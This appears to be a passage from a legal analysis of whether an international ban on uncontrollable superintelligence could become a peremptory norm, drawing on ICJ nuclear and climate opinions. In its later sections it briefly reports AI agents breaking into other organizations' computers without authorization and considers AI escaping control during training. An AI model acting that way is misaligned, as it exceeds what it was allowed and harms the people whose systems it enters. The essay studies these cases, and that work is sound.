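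Acts that involved some sacrifice would be more convincing. A government might cancel a profitable data centre and say that the law required it, or protest that a foreign project was illegal as well as dangerous. For step two, the best evidence would be a legal opinion like the American one on Afghanistan in 1979, but about a joint AI project. Governments that worry about AI currently ask for tests, standards and further talks, which implies that they regard AI development itself as lawful.

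The United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 may be an early opportunity for states to support a ban. Burnham has said that the country wants to broker a global AI agreement then. The G20 includes the United States, China and other large economies from every inhabited continent. Its members are too few to make up the necessary majority, and the most likely result is another promise of safe development. But if other members called uncontrolled superintelligence unlawful, the United States and China would have to decide how to respond. Replying that their own projects were under control would help the ban much more than replying that the matter was nobody else's business.

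## How survival arguments fared over nuclear weapons and the climate

Too few governments accept an AI ban, so an advocate might argue that the danger to humanity makes up for the missing acceptance. Lawyers have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons and climate change. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) agreed that both dangers were immense, but it did not find a peremptory ban in either case. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did find one for the climate in 2025, by four votes to three.

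### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its answer, the International Court of Justice (1996) observed that these weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It did not conclude that the law must therefore forbid them. Its main findings were:

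| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No treaty or custom bans their threat or use completely and for everyone | 11 to 3 |
| Any use must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| Their use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not say whether it would do so in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote |
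| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament and complete it | Unanimous |

The tied vote is slightly misleading. Three of the seven judges who voted against that finding did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. So ten of the fourteen judges thought using them would at least generally be unlawful.

The Court first looked for a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons. States had written treaties to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but their nuclear treaties mostly limited who could have the weapons and where states could place or test them. The Court thought these nuclear treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

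The Court then looked for a customary rule against using nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945. Some states replied that circumstances justifying the weapons' use had never arisen, and relied on deterrence, the policy of discouraging attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. States were so divided over whether non-use reflected a legal duty that the Court could not find any *opinio juris*.

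Majorities in the General Assembly had been declaring the use of nuclear weapons unlawful since 1961. But the Court found only a "nascent" *opinio juris*, because many states had voted against these resolutions or abstained, and several still practised deterrence. It also noted that in the 1961 resolution the Assembly had argued for illegality by applying general rules of war to nuclear weapons, when it could simply have cited a specific ban if one had existed.

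Thirty-five years of UN votes against nuclear weapons did not create a customary ban, because states that had the weapons or relied on an ally's openly continued to do so. This is discouraging for campaigners who hope that repeated votes will turn an AI ban into custom. The General Assembly has not yet passed even one resolution calling the development of superintelligence unlawful.

Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, the president of the International Court of Justice, was very sympathetic to the survival argument. Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, described humanity as living under "a kind of suspended sentence" and thought that modern law reflected a "collective juridical conscience" as well as the will of states. But he also wrote that the Court "could not say what the law does not say". The Court made the same point in its opinion, writing that it "states the existing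 law and does not legislate".

### What the Court meant by "intransgressible"

Some states told the Court that the main rules of humanitarian law were *jus cogens*. The Court declined to decide this. The General Assembly had asked whether nuclear weapons were lawful. To answer, the Court had to say which rules applied and with what result, but in its view it did not have to say what rank those rules had.

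The International Court of Justice nevertheless called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible principles of international customary law", but did not define the phrase. It may mean only that these rules bind states that never ratified the Geneva Conventions, as any customary rule would. Or it may mean that states cannot agree to set the rules aside, which would make them peremptory in effect.

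The International Law Commission (ILC) chose the stronger reading in 2001. It said that, given the Court's description of the basic rules of humanitarian law, it "would also seem justified to treat these as peremptory" (quoted in Škiljan 2026, *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*). Those rules are now on the ILC's list of peremptory norms, perhaps partly because of one adjective in the Court's opinion, which expressly left open whether they were peremptory.

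Even on the stronger reading, the peremptory rules govern how states fight. They forbid attacks on civilians, for example, but they don't mention particular weapons. The United Kingdom told the Court that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The Court was not persuaded that such limited use was realistic but could not rule it out.

A similar gap would appear with AI. Peremptory law already forbids massacring civilians, whether soldiers or autonomous weapons carry out the killing, but that doesn't mean it forbids building such weapons. And the law of armed conflict has few rules that apply to a company training a dangerous model in peacetime.

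### When a state's own survival is at stake

The Court gave three reasons for leaving open the case of extreme self-defence:

- Every state has a fundamental right to survival, and so a right to defend itself when its survival is at stake.
- An "appreciable section of the international community" had relied on deterrence for many years.
- Nuclear states had reserved a right to use the weapons in some circumstances when they joined treaties creating nuclear-free zones, and the other members had not objected.

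States that defended limited use had not explained exactly when it would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate into full nuclear war. The Court therefore felt unable to accept their view, but it also could not conclude that every conceivable use would be illegal.

Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting in the same International Court of Justice case, wrote that a state has an imperative need to defend itself and a "no less imperative need" not to endanger the human species while doing so. If the two needs cannot be reconciled, one must give way. Bedjaoui thought it would be "quite foolhardy" to put a single state's survival above humanity's without hesitation, because a nuclear strike made to save one country could escalate until it killed everyone.

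A government that said it needed superintelligence to survive would have weaker support for its claim today than the nuclear states had in 1996. Those states had openly followed a policy of deterrence for decades, with the support of many allies, and no comparable doctrine exists for superintelligence. But if several governments announced that they needed superintelligence to survive, and others went along with it, a future court might treat that practice much as the ICJ treated deterrence. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to seek acceptance of the ban before such a doctrine develops.

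Building a superintelligence that nobody could control is harder to describe as self-defence than keeping nuclear weapons, which strengthens the case for a ban. Deterrence requires a weapon that stays under its owner's control, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would not reliably protect the state that built it.

### Judge Weeramantry's dissent

Christopher Weeramantry, a judge from Sri Lanka, thought the majority had been far too cautious. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996), he argued over more than 120 pages that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances.

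Weeramantry argued that nobody could use a nuclear weapon without breaking rules that were already peremptory. These included the rules against causing unnecessary suffering, failing to distinguish civilians from soldiers, harming neutral countries, committing genocide and doing lasting damage to the environment. He did not claim that states had accepted a peremptory ban on nuclear weapons by name. The World Health Organization had estimated that a nuclear war could kill between one million and one billion people, and radiation would spread beyond the countries at war.

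This argument cleverly avoids the need for acceptance, because a new technology doesn't need its own norm if every use of it violates an old one. But it depends on the old rules being peremptory and on every use breaking them. Weeramantry said the rules were peremptory because setting them aside would negate "the basic considerations of humanity which they are intended to protect". The ILC considers such an argument from importance insufficient. The majority was also not certain that every use would break the rules.

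In his dissent, Weeramantry quoted the American writer Jonathan Schell, who argued in 1982 that no sane person would deliberately extinguish the human species. If extinction came, it would be through "a kind of inadvertence", as a side effect of pursuing some other aim, such as defending one's country. Schell argued that people could run this risk only while they failed to acknowledge its size. Most researchers who fear extinction from AI have a similar accident in mind.

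Weeramantry also gave weight to public opinion. The Court had received nearly two million signatures against nuclear weapons, mostly from Japan, and more than a million others were stored elsewhere. Weeramantry thought they were "not without legal relevance", because a clause in the laws of war, first adopted in 1899, protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. The majority agreed that the clause covered nuclear weapons but still found no complete ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which had roughly 68,000 signatures by late 2025, would be unlikely to do more to establish a ban.

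Even Weeramantry's dissent, the most radical judicial opinion on nuclear weapons, offers no direct support for banning development, as an AI ban would. He expressly left aside whether states may possess, assemble, test or spread nuclear weapons, because the General Assembly had asked only about their threat and use.

An advocate could reply that this distinction matters less for AI. A warhead in a silo normally harms nobody until someone decides to launch it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might escape control during training or testing, before anyone decides to use it. If so, developing the system would carry much of the risk that lawyers associate with using a weapon. This is probably the best way to adapt Weeramantry's argument, but it relies on the disputed prediction that such systems will behave dangerously.

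### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

States frustrated with the lack of disarmament eventually wrote the missing treaty. On 7 July 2017, a UN conference in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away.

The treaty bans developing nuclear weapons as well as testing, possessing, using or threatening to use them, so it resembles the proposed AI ban more closely than anything the Court considered in 1996. It entered into force in January 2021 and had 74 parties by late 2025. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties declared that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law, but they did not say the same of possession by states outside the treaty.

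On the day of the vote in 2017, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they did not intend ever to join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it reflected customary law or contributed to its development. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018. The drafters evidently wanted the five governments to be able to say, if the treaty ever did produce a customary ban, that they had objected from the start.

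A peremptory norm would bind even states that object to it, but the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a long way from creating one, because it lacks the support of the "very large and representative majority" of states that such a norm requires. A little over 60 percent of the world's states voted for the treaty, and fewer than 40 percent have joined. Support is strong in Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, but only a few European countries are parties.

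The treaty may still have done some good by stigmatizing the weapons, and its supporters never expected the nuclear states to sign immediately. But if an AI treaty were negotiated without the United States and China, their governments might respond the same way, by formally stating that it had no legal effect on states that had not joined.

### Does the ban on genocide already cover nuclear weapons?

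Swazo and Islam (2024), in *The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide*, argue instead from the ban on genocide, which is already peremptory. If using nuclear weapons amounts to genocide, nobody has to show separately that states accept a peremptory ban on their use.

Swazo and Islam start from a 1998 judgment of the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which described a national group as people who share a citizenship. On that definition, a country's citizens are a protected group. A government that launches a nuclear attack on that country knows it will kill enormous numbers of them, and Swazo and Islam take this as clear evidence of intent to destroy the group, at least in part. They extend the argument to threats because the ICJ said in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if the use itself would be. They concede that merely possessing the weapons is not genocide,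 but think aiming them at an enemy's cities strengthens the evidence of genocidal intent.

This argument's weakness is that it infers intent from knowledge. A government can know that an attack will kill a million people but be aiming at something else, such as ending a war. Some states argued for a similar inference before the ICJ in 1996, and the Court replied that it could find the necessary intent only by looking at the circumstances of each case. Under the Court's established test, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but a nuclear strike on a missile base would have an obvious military explanation.

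Swazo and Islam make two concessions that weaken their case more than they seem to recognize. They admit it would be difficult to show that American leaders bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki to destroy the Japanese as a group. Those are the only two nuclear attacks in history, and if neither was clearly genocide, it is hard to maintain that every use of nuclear weapons would be. They also accept that a small nuclear weapon used against an army in the desert might not kill indiscriminately.

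For AI the argument is weaker still, since the catastrophe that most researchers fear would be an accident.

The article also makes a more general argument that does not depend on intent. It uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "principle of salience". Under this principle, if a significant number of states with a significant population agree on a code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to follow it, provided this would make the international order more legitimate. Swazo and Islam think peremptory norms should rest on this principle instead of on consent.

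Dworkin's principle could support an AI ban, since a treaty that reduced the risk of extinction would plausibly make the international order more legitimate. But states would have to agree on the treaty first. Even then, a duty to follow such a treaty would be weaker than a peremptory norm, because it would not void conflicting treaties.

Swazo and Islam also suggest that the world's non-nuclear states are a large enough majority to bind the nine that have nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that allies of nuclear states complicate the count. 29 members of NATO have no nuclear weapons but belong to an alliance that relies on them, and Japan, South Korea and Australia also depend on American protection. A more basic flaw in the count is that most governments want a world without nuclear weapons but do not necessarily believe that the law already forbids them. It is also easy to assume that governments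 that say they want AI to be safe believe the law already forbids developing dangerous AI.

### The International Law Commission and massive pollution

Environmental lawyers had reason to hope for better. In 1976 the ILC was drafting rules on when states are responsible for breaking international law, and draft article 19 called the worst breaches "international crimes". It gave four kinds of example: aggression; keeping a colony by force; mass violations of human rights, such as slavery, genocide and apartheid; and violations of rules essential to protecting the human environment, such as those against massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas.

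In a passage that Weeramantry quoted twenty years later, the ILC said that such environmental rules had become "so deeply rooted in the conscience of mankind" that they were particularly essential. It also regarded the rules behind these international crimes as a narrower group than peremptory norms, which implies that it considered the rule against massive pollution peremptory.

Many governments disliked the idea that a state could be a criminal, and the International Law Commission (ILC) dropped it before finishing the project in 2001. The final text refers instead to serious breaches of peremptory norms. Of the 1976 examples, only the rule against massive pollution is missing from the annex that the ILC adopted in 2022. The others survive in some form, and the rule on colonies appears as the right of self-determination.

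The annex is not exhaustive, so the omission does not prove that the rule lacks peremptory rank. But the 1976 draft listed the rule alongside the bans on genocide and slavery, and almost half a century later the ILC left it out. This suggests that eminent lawyers can believe a rule is essential to life on Earth without states coming to treat it as peremptory. A statement by AI experts, or even by the ILC, might have as little effect.

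### The Inter-American Court's climate opinion

The survival argument had its greatest success in July 2025. Chile and Colombia had asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states must do about the climate emergency, and in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 the court declared a new peremptory norm. It prohibits human conduct that "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem", which "makes life possible for species".

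The vote on this point was four to three. The court's president at the time, Nancy Hernández López, dissented with Judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg.

The word "may" extends the prohibition to conduct that only risks the damage, as "could" does in the proposed AI ban. The court's formula leaves open how likely the damage has to be before the prohibition applies.

Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, by the lawyer Markus Gehring, sets out the court's reasoning. People cannot enjoy the rights to life and health without a functioning ecosystem, so protecting it is a condition of having any human rights. The court considered the prohibition necessary to fulfil existing human rights obligations, because nothing else could guarantee them. It saw support for the prohibition in general principles of law and a growing international consensus, and no conflict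 with existing rules. It also relied on the principle of effectiveness, which holds that a legal duty should achieve its purpose. A duty to avoid irreversible damage would not do so if states could set it aside by treaty.

Much of this reasoning would apply to AI almost unchanged. Human rights depend on the survival of human beings at least as much as on forests and oceans. The court also used the vocabulary of AI safety when it said states had "reached consensus on existential risks".

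The reasoning also has the faults of the philosophical survival argument. Almost any duty would be more effective if states could never agree to an exception, so effectiveness alone would make far too many rules peremptory. The ILC's test also requires states to believe that they may never contract out of a ban, and the consensus the court described shows only that they consider certain conduct dangerous.

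The speed of the change is also suspicious. In November 2023 the same court decided a case about La Oroya, a Peruvian town that a metal smelter had polluted for decades. It said that the survival of species called for the "progressive recognition" of a peremptory ban on such damage. In May 2025, when the judges adopted OC-32/25, they treated the ban as existing law. It is hard to identify anything governments did in those eighteen months to bring this about.

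#### How states and scholars responded

The best evidence of what states think comes from the climate case before the ICJ at about the same time. Burkina Faso argued that protecting the climate was already a *jus cogens* obligation. Panama and Ghana raised the possibility that the prohibition of large-scale atmospheric pollution was also *jus cogens*. Vanuatu and Kiribati suggested that the right to a healthy environment might have peremptory status, and El Salvador asked the Court whether the right was acquiring that status. Barbados and Saint Lucia cited the La Oroya judgment with approval. Several other states denied that some or all climate rules were peremptory.

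Gehring supports the Inter-American Court's conclusion but admits that the court did not follow the ILC's method. The Columbia Law School article suggests that the court's heavy reliance on effectiveness may reveal "a certain unease" about the lack of global recognition. Gehring proposes that lawyers should interpret the requirement of acceptance "more dynamically" when human life is at stake, and observes that the states in favour came from all parts of the world.

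That overstates the evidence. The states that Gehring names are all from Africa, the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean, with none from Europe or Asia. None is a major producer of greenhouse gases, and some only raised a question. Reading the test "dynamically" would also remove its protection against a court acting on its own view of the danger, just when the court is most tempted to do so.

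### The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025

Three weeks after the Inter-American Court published its opinion, the ICJ issued its own. It agreed unanimously that climate change is an existential problem of planetary proportions. It held that customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and said that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole.

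The ICJ did not find that any climate duty was peremptory, though several governments had invited it to. As in 1996, its silence is not a rejection, and a later case could return to the question. But the ICJ imposed demanding duties on every state without using *jus cogens*, which undermines the Inter-American Court's claim that only a peremptory norm could guarantee the necessary protection.

The ICJ's opinion may be a better model for AI than OC-32/25. A government could already argue that custom requires states to take care that AI companies on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad. It would not need to show that states accept a ban, or that they accept it as one they may never set aside. The duty would probably require supervision and safety testing of the most dangerous projects. It might require a government to stop a project whose risks nobody could control, although the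 ICJ did not consider that kind of case.

### What carries over to AI

Lawyers arguing about nuclear weapons and climate change could rely on much firmer science than lawyers arguing about AI can. The effects of a nuclear weapon on a city were well known. On climate change, the ICJ could use reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. AI researchers still disagree about whether advanced systems would threaten humanity. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually narrow the disagreement, but that would be only a first step, because scientific agreement was not enough to produce a peremptory norm at the ICJ in either the nuclear or the climate case.

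A court could identify who had broken an AI ban more easily than who had broken a ban on severe climate damage. Climate damage builds up from billions of cars, farms and power stations. If two governments agreed to open a large coalfield, its emissions alone might not destroy any ecosystem, so it is unclear whether OC-32/25 would make their agreement void. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, and a single system might cause a catastrophe by itself. The court would have more trouble deciding when the AI ban had been broken, because a dangerous system may look much like a harmless one until it acts.

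Judges dealing with nuclear weapons and the climate also had treaties to build on. The ICJ's unanimous finding that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament rested mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had about 182 parties. No AI treaty contains a similar promise. If states find a ban on development too ambitious, they could start with a more modest promise to negotiate one in good faith, though the nuclear experience is not reassuring. The Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom for failing to pursue disarmament talks, and in 2016 the ICJ dismissed the case by the president's casting vote because it found no legal dispute between the two countries.

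The 1972 treaty on biological weapons is more encouraging, because it bans developing them and nearly every state has joined. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military value in the weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a vast programme for years, which shows the risk of a treaty without inspections. Even this ban is not on the ILC's list of peremptory norms, so near-universal membership does not automatically give a ban that rank.

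If a case about AI came before an international court soon, the Inter-American Court would probably be the most receptive. Any member of the Organization of American States may ask it for an advisory opinion on human rights in the region. The wording of OC-32/25 would not be enough for an advocate to rely on, because an AI that killed every human might leave the rest of the ecosystem in good condition. But the court could extend its reasoning from ecosystems to human existence in a few paragraphs.

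Such an opinion would have limited authority. Only about twenty countries, including Brazil and Mexico, accept the court's power to decide cases against them. The United States has never ratified the convention that grants this power, and Canada has never signed it. Under the ILC's method, an international court's decision only helps to identify what states accept. An opinion on AI could still influence national courts in Latin America, many of which follow the court's interpretations, and their judgments would count as evidence of their own states' views. But the opinion would do little to show what China, India or the United States accepts.

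## What peremptory rank would change for a state that refuses

Suppose a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI became peremptory in 2035. One state objected to the ban from the start and still does. A private company on its territory is training a system that the ban covers, and the government knows and lets it continue.

A state that refuses the ban need not be a superpower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If the ban were peremptory, the 2022 conclusions would give other governments several legal arguments against the refusing state that ordinary custom would not, but few means of enforcement.

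### Why its objection would stop working

As a persistent objector, the host state could ignore the ban while it was only customary law. Under conclusion 14, the ban binds the state once it becomes peremptory, even though the state has agreed to nothing new.

Only a rule of general international law can become peremptory, and such a rule is supposed to apply to every state, so a custom that exempts persistent objectors does not seem to qualify. The International Law Commission answers that a few objectors do not stop a general custom from forming. Their objection only prevents other states from relying on the rule against them, for as long as they keep objecting. That exemption "falls away" when the community of states accepts the rule as peremptory. Chile, Iran, Mexico and South Africa are among the governments that have told the United Nations that persistent objection has no place in peremptory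 law.

The legal scholar Erika de Wet, in *Entrenching international values through positive law* (2019), reports a justification, based on consent, for binding a state that rejects a peremptory norm. On this account, states accept such a norm twice, first as custom and then as a rule that allows no derogation. By consenting to this process, they implicitly consent to letting a large majority bind a dissenter. Apartheid South Africa claimed to be a persistent objector to the ban on racial discrimination, and other states universally rejected the claim.

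Implied consent is a weak basis for binding a state like France, which voted against the Vienna Convention and never joined it. A better argument may be that the objector's exemption is itself only a rule of custom. Under conclusion 14, an ordinary customary rule ceases to exist to the extent that it conflicts with a new peremptory norm, and nothing suggests that the exemption is any different.

### Agreements to build the system

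The host state might sign a treaty in which a neighbour agrees to supply electricity and chips in return for a share of the finished system. If they sign it after 2035, the treaty is void under conclusion 10. Under conclusion 11, this applies to the whole treaty, including harmless parts such as a chapter on weather forecasting.

The rule is less strict for a treaty that states signed in 2030, before the ban became peremptory. The treaty's chapter on weather stays in force if it can operate without the part that the ban forbids, if that part was not an essential reason for signing, and if continuing to apply the rest of the treaty would not be unjust.

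If a treaty was void from the start because it conflicted with a peremptory norm, governments must undo the consequences of acting on its forbidden provisions as far as possible. For AI, this might mean deleting a trained model. If the treaty was valid until a new peremptory norm emerged, governments generally don't have to undo what they lawfully did under it, and they may keep the results unless keeping them would itself violate the new norm. A ban only on developing dangerous AI might therefore let them keep a model they finished before the norm emerged. To prevent this, drafters would have to ban possession and use too.

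Under the conclusions, if the host state joined an AI treaty with a reservation exempting its military laboratories, the reservation would not affect the peremptory ban. Nor could the UN Security Council oblige anyone to support a banned project. The United Kingdom and Russia disliked this limit on the Council, and the United Kingdom said no practice supported refusing to obey a binding resolution on such grounds. The International Law Commission thought it highly unlikely that a resolution would openly conflict with a peremptory norm.

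Conclusion 20 would probably matter more often. Many treaties would conflict with the ban only in some situations. For example, a trade agreement might require the neighbour to allow chip exports to the host state. Lawyers should then read the agreement, as far as its wording allows, as not covering chips for the banned project. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice similarly relied on the right of self-determination when it read a trade agreement with Morocco as excluding Western Sahara.

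A government that wants to stop performing a treaty altogether should follow the procedure in conclusion 21. It should notify the other states concerned in writing and normally wait at least three months. If one objects, the two states should try to settle the dispute peacefully. If they have not settled it within twelve months and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the government should keep waiting until the dispute is resolved.

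A case at the Court can take years, and the company might finish training long before the judges ruled. However, this procedure is only a recommendation, though a similar one binds most members of the Vienna Convention. It allows the initial three-month period to be shortened in "cases of special urgency", which would plausibly include a dangerous training run. It also applies only to a government that wants to set aside a treaty or another legal rule, so nobody has to wait three months before protesting about the training itself.

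So far the power to void treaties has had little visible effect. In 1964 Cyprus told the Security Council that a treaty which Turkey read as allowing it to intervene on the island would violate peremptory law. Some Arab states made the same argument about the 1978 Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel, citing the Palestinians' right of self-determination. According to de Wet, neither argument affected the treaty's validity. Governments planning a banned AI project would also be unlikely to describe it candidly in a treaty. The rule might have most of its effect before anyone signs, when a government's lawyers warn that the other side could later abandon the agreement.

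### Why it could not blame a rival

International law often excuses a breach if the state shows that it had no other way to avert a grave danger or was responding to another state's earlier breach. Conclusion 18 removes these excuses when the breached rule is peremptory.

Two arbitrations with foreign investors illustrate the difference. A 2005 case against Argentina involved no peremptory norm, so the tribunal felt obliged to consider the state's argument that its economic crisis had made its conduct necessary. In 2015 another tribunal refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for racial discrimination in a case about the seizure of white-owned farms.

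For AI, the most important excuse is that a rival started first. The International Law Commission gives the example that one genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide. By the same reasoning, one country's banned project would not entitle another to start its own. This might be the biggest legal change for a government in a race, and also the rule it would find hardest to obey, because it could believe that obeying meant losing.

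The host state would therefore probably deny that the ban covers its company's system instead of making excuses. It might say that the system is less capable than critics think or that reliable controls are in place. Resolving the dispute would then depend on how states had defined the ban, and conclusion 18 would not help.

### When is the company's project the state's breach?

A company's conduct is not normally attributed to its government, so the case against the host state would rest on the part of the ban that forbids states to allow dangerous development. As with the duty to prevent genocide, other states would have to show that the government knew or should have known of the project and failed to do what it reasonably could to stop it.

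That is easy if the government licensed the project, but harder if nobody outside the company understood what the system could do. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) describes several recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. If developers can fail to predict their own systems' behaviour, a government can plausibly claim that it was surprised too.

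Courts and governments have mostly given peremptory rank to prohibitions. De Wet observes that they have not broadly accepted that positive duties, which require a state to act, share this rank. If states gave peremptory rank only to the rule that governments must not develop dangerous AI themselves, the duty to stop private companies would remain ordinary custom, and the host state would still be exempt from it as a persistent objector. Companies build nearly all frontier AI, so this exemption would defeat most of the ban's purpose. States that supported the ban would need to say explicitly that both the prohibition on governments and the duty to stop companies were peremptory.

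### Who could complain, and to which court?

Conclusion 17 lets any state complain of the breach, even one that has suffered no injury. Samoa, for example, could demand that the host state stop the training and guarantee not to resume it. Samoa could also demand reparation for victims, but not for itself unless it was one of them.

However, it might not be able to take this demand to the ICJ. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda, the Court held that the involvement of a peremptory norm "cannot of itself provide a basis for the jurisdiction of the Court". Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention but rejected the clause that sends disputes to the Court, so the case failed. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both had accepted that clause.

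A state that had always opposed an AI ban would be unlikely to join an AI treaty that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. More than 70 states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance for many kinds of dispute, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s and China has none in force. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the refusing state's consent, but the opinion would not bind that state.

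#### State immunity

National courts would not be much help against the host government either. In 2004 Italy's highest court allowed Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported for forced labour in 1944, to sue Germany. The judges thought Germany's immunity should give way to the values behind peremptory norms.

The ICJ rejected this reasoning in *Germany v. Italy* (2012). It distinguished rules about whether conduct is lawful from rules about which court may hear a case. Immunity is the second kind, so a judge can grant it without approving of what the state did, and a peremptory norm against the conduct doesn't conflict with it or override it. Italy's Constitutional Court resisted the judgment in 2014, but de Wet finds that courts have generally remained reluctant to set immunity aside, even for violations of peremptory prohibitions.

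If the banned system later killed people in a neighbouring country, their families probably could not sue the host state in their own courts. They might have more success suing the company, because state immunity does not normally protect a private business. They would still need a national law under which the company was liable.

### What other governments would have to do

Conclusion 19 adds duties for all other states when a breach is serious, meaning a gross or systematic failure to fulfil the obligation. Openly licensing and funding the banned project would probably qualify, while overlooking a hidden laboratory probably would not.

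Other states must then cooperate to end the breach by lawful means. In 2001 the International Law Commission doubted whether this duty was yet customary law, but by 2022 it considered the duty established. States can cooperate in a small coalition or through the United Nations, as they did in April 2022 when the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council over the war in Ukraine. The duty does not specify how much each government has to do, so a reluctant one might only criticize the breach in a speech and keep trading with the state responsible.

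Under Conclusion 19, states also may not recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. The commentary limits the ban on help to maintaining a situation that a breach has already created. Help with the breach itself falls under the ordinary law on complicity, which makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another to do something that would be unlawful for both. Another country that supplies chips for running the finished system would therefore be covered by Conclusion 19, while one that supplies chips for the training run would be covered by the law on complicity. A supplier government could be in the wrong in either case, though for training chips its critics would have to prove what it knew.

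#### Refusing to recognize an AI model

The duty not to recognize an unlawful situation is easiest to understand when a state has seized land and other governments refuse to treat it as the invader's. Berkes (2026), in *Article 41 ARSIWA in Action*, notes the common criticism that the duty is hard to apply when no territory is involved, as with modern forms of slavery. The same problem arises with a trained AI model.

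Courts could deal with some of it through property law. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it transferred Kuwaiti airliners to its own state airline. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, refused in 2002 to give the transfer legal effect. Foreign courts might similarly refuse to protect trade secrets in a banned model or enforce contracts to use it.

Berkes suggests the EU's regulation on forced labour as another model. It prohibits businesses from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, any product made with forced labour. The European Commission published guidelines and a database of risks in June 2026, and enforcement begins on 14 December 2027. Berkes argues that the regulation may be particularly well suited to carrying out the duties of non-recognition and non-assistance, even though the EU wrote it as market regulation.

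An AI equivalent of the EU's forced-labour regulation could exclude a banned model's services from a market of about 450 million people. This would put pressure directly on the company, without anyone having to prove that its government was responsible. But nobody yet knows how well the regulation will work. An online service may also be easier to disguise than a shipment of cotton, and losing European customers would not deter a government that wanted the system for its army.

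The EU also doesn't need a peremptory norm to exclude dangerous AI models from its market, which it could do now if its members agreed. Peremptory rank would matter more for governments that prefer to stay neutral, because they could no longer say the dispute didn't concern them.

### Could another state bomb the data centre?

A peremptory AI ban would not permit a government to destroy a data centre in the refusing state, even if it believed a training run there might kill everyone. States may use only lawful means to end a breach, and the ban on aggression is peremptory too.

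The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which considers sabotage as a way to slow a rival's AI development, starts from the general ban on force. There are three exceptions:

- the state where the operation takes place consents to it
- the UN Security Council authorizes force
- a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack

The host state would not consent to the use of force. The Security Council could authorize force, with or without a peremptory AI ban, if it considered the project a threat to international peace. If the host were one of the five permanent members, or a close ally of one, a veto would probably block authorization.

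#### Self-defence against a training run

Training a model is not an armed attack, and the host state may not intend to harm anyone. An advocate of force could reply that other states might have no time to respond once a superintelligence became dangerous, so they should be allowed to act against a sufficiently grave threat before it is imminent. But a government could nearly always find an expert to forecast such a threat, and this rule would let it bomb a rival's laboratories on that basis.

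The closest precedent weighs against this argument. In June 1981 Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq would have used it to make bombs. That November the General Assembly strongly condemned the attack as a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression". States have reacted less consistently since then. Few protested when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, but silence about one strike does not establish a general right to destroy dangerous technology before it is used.

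The attacker could not plead necessity either, because Conclusion 18 applies to aggression just as it applies to dangerous AI. Both governments could therefore be in breach of peremptory law at once. It is less clear whether a small act of sabotage would breach peremptory law, because the peremptory ban on force may cover only aggression. A cyber operation that briefly disabled some servers might not count as force. It might still violate the host's sovereignty, although EJIL: Talk! notes continuing debate over whether customary law contains a separate duty to respect sovereignty.

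If a clause like the one in MIRI's draft on disrupting superintelligence development authorized attacks that amounted to aggression, the whole treaty would be void, including its limits on training. Lawyers could try to save the treaty by reading the clause as covering only operations that would be lawful without it, but it would be safer for drafters to state that limit in the text.

#### What recent writing on data centres adds

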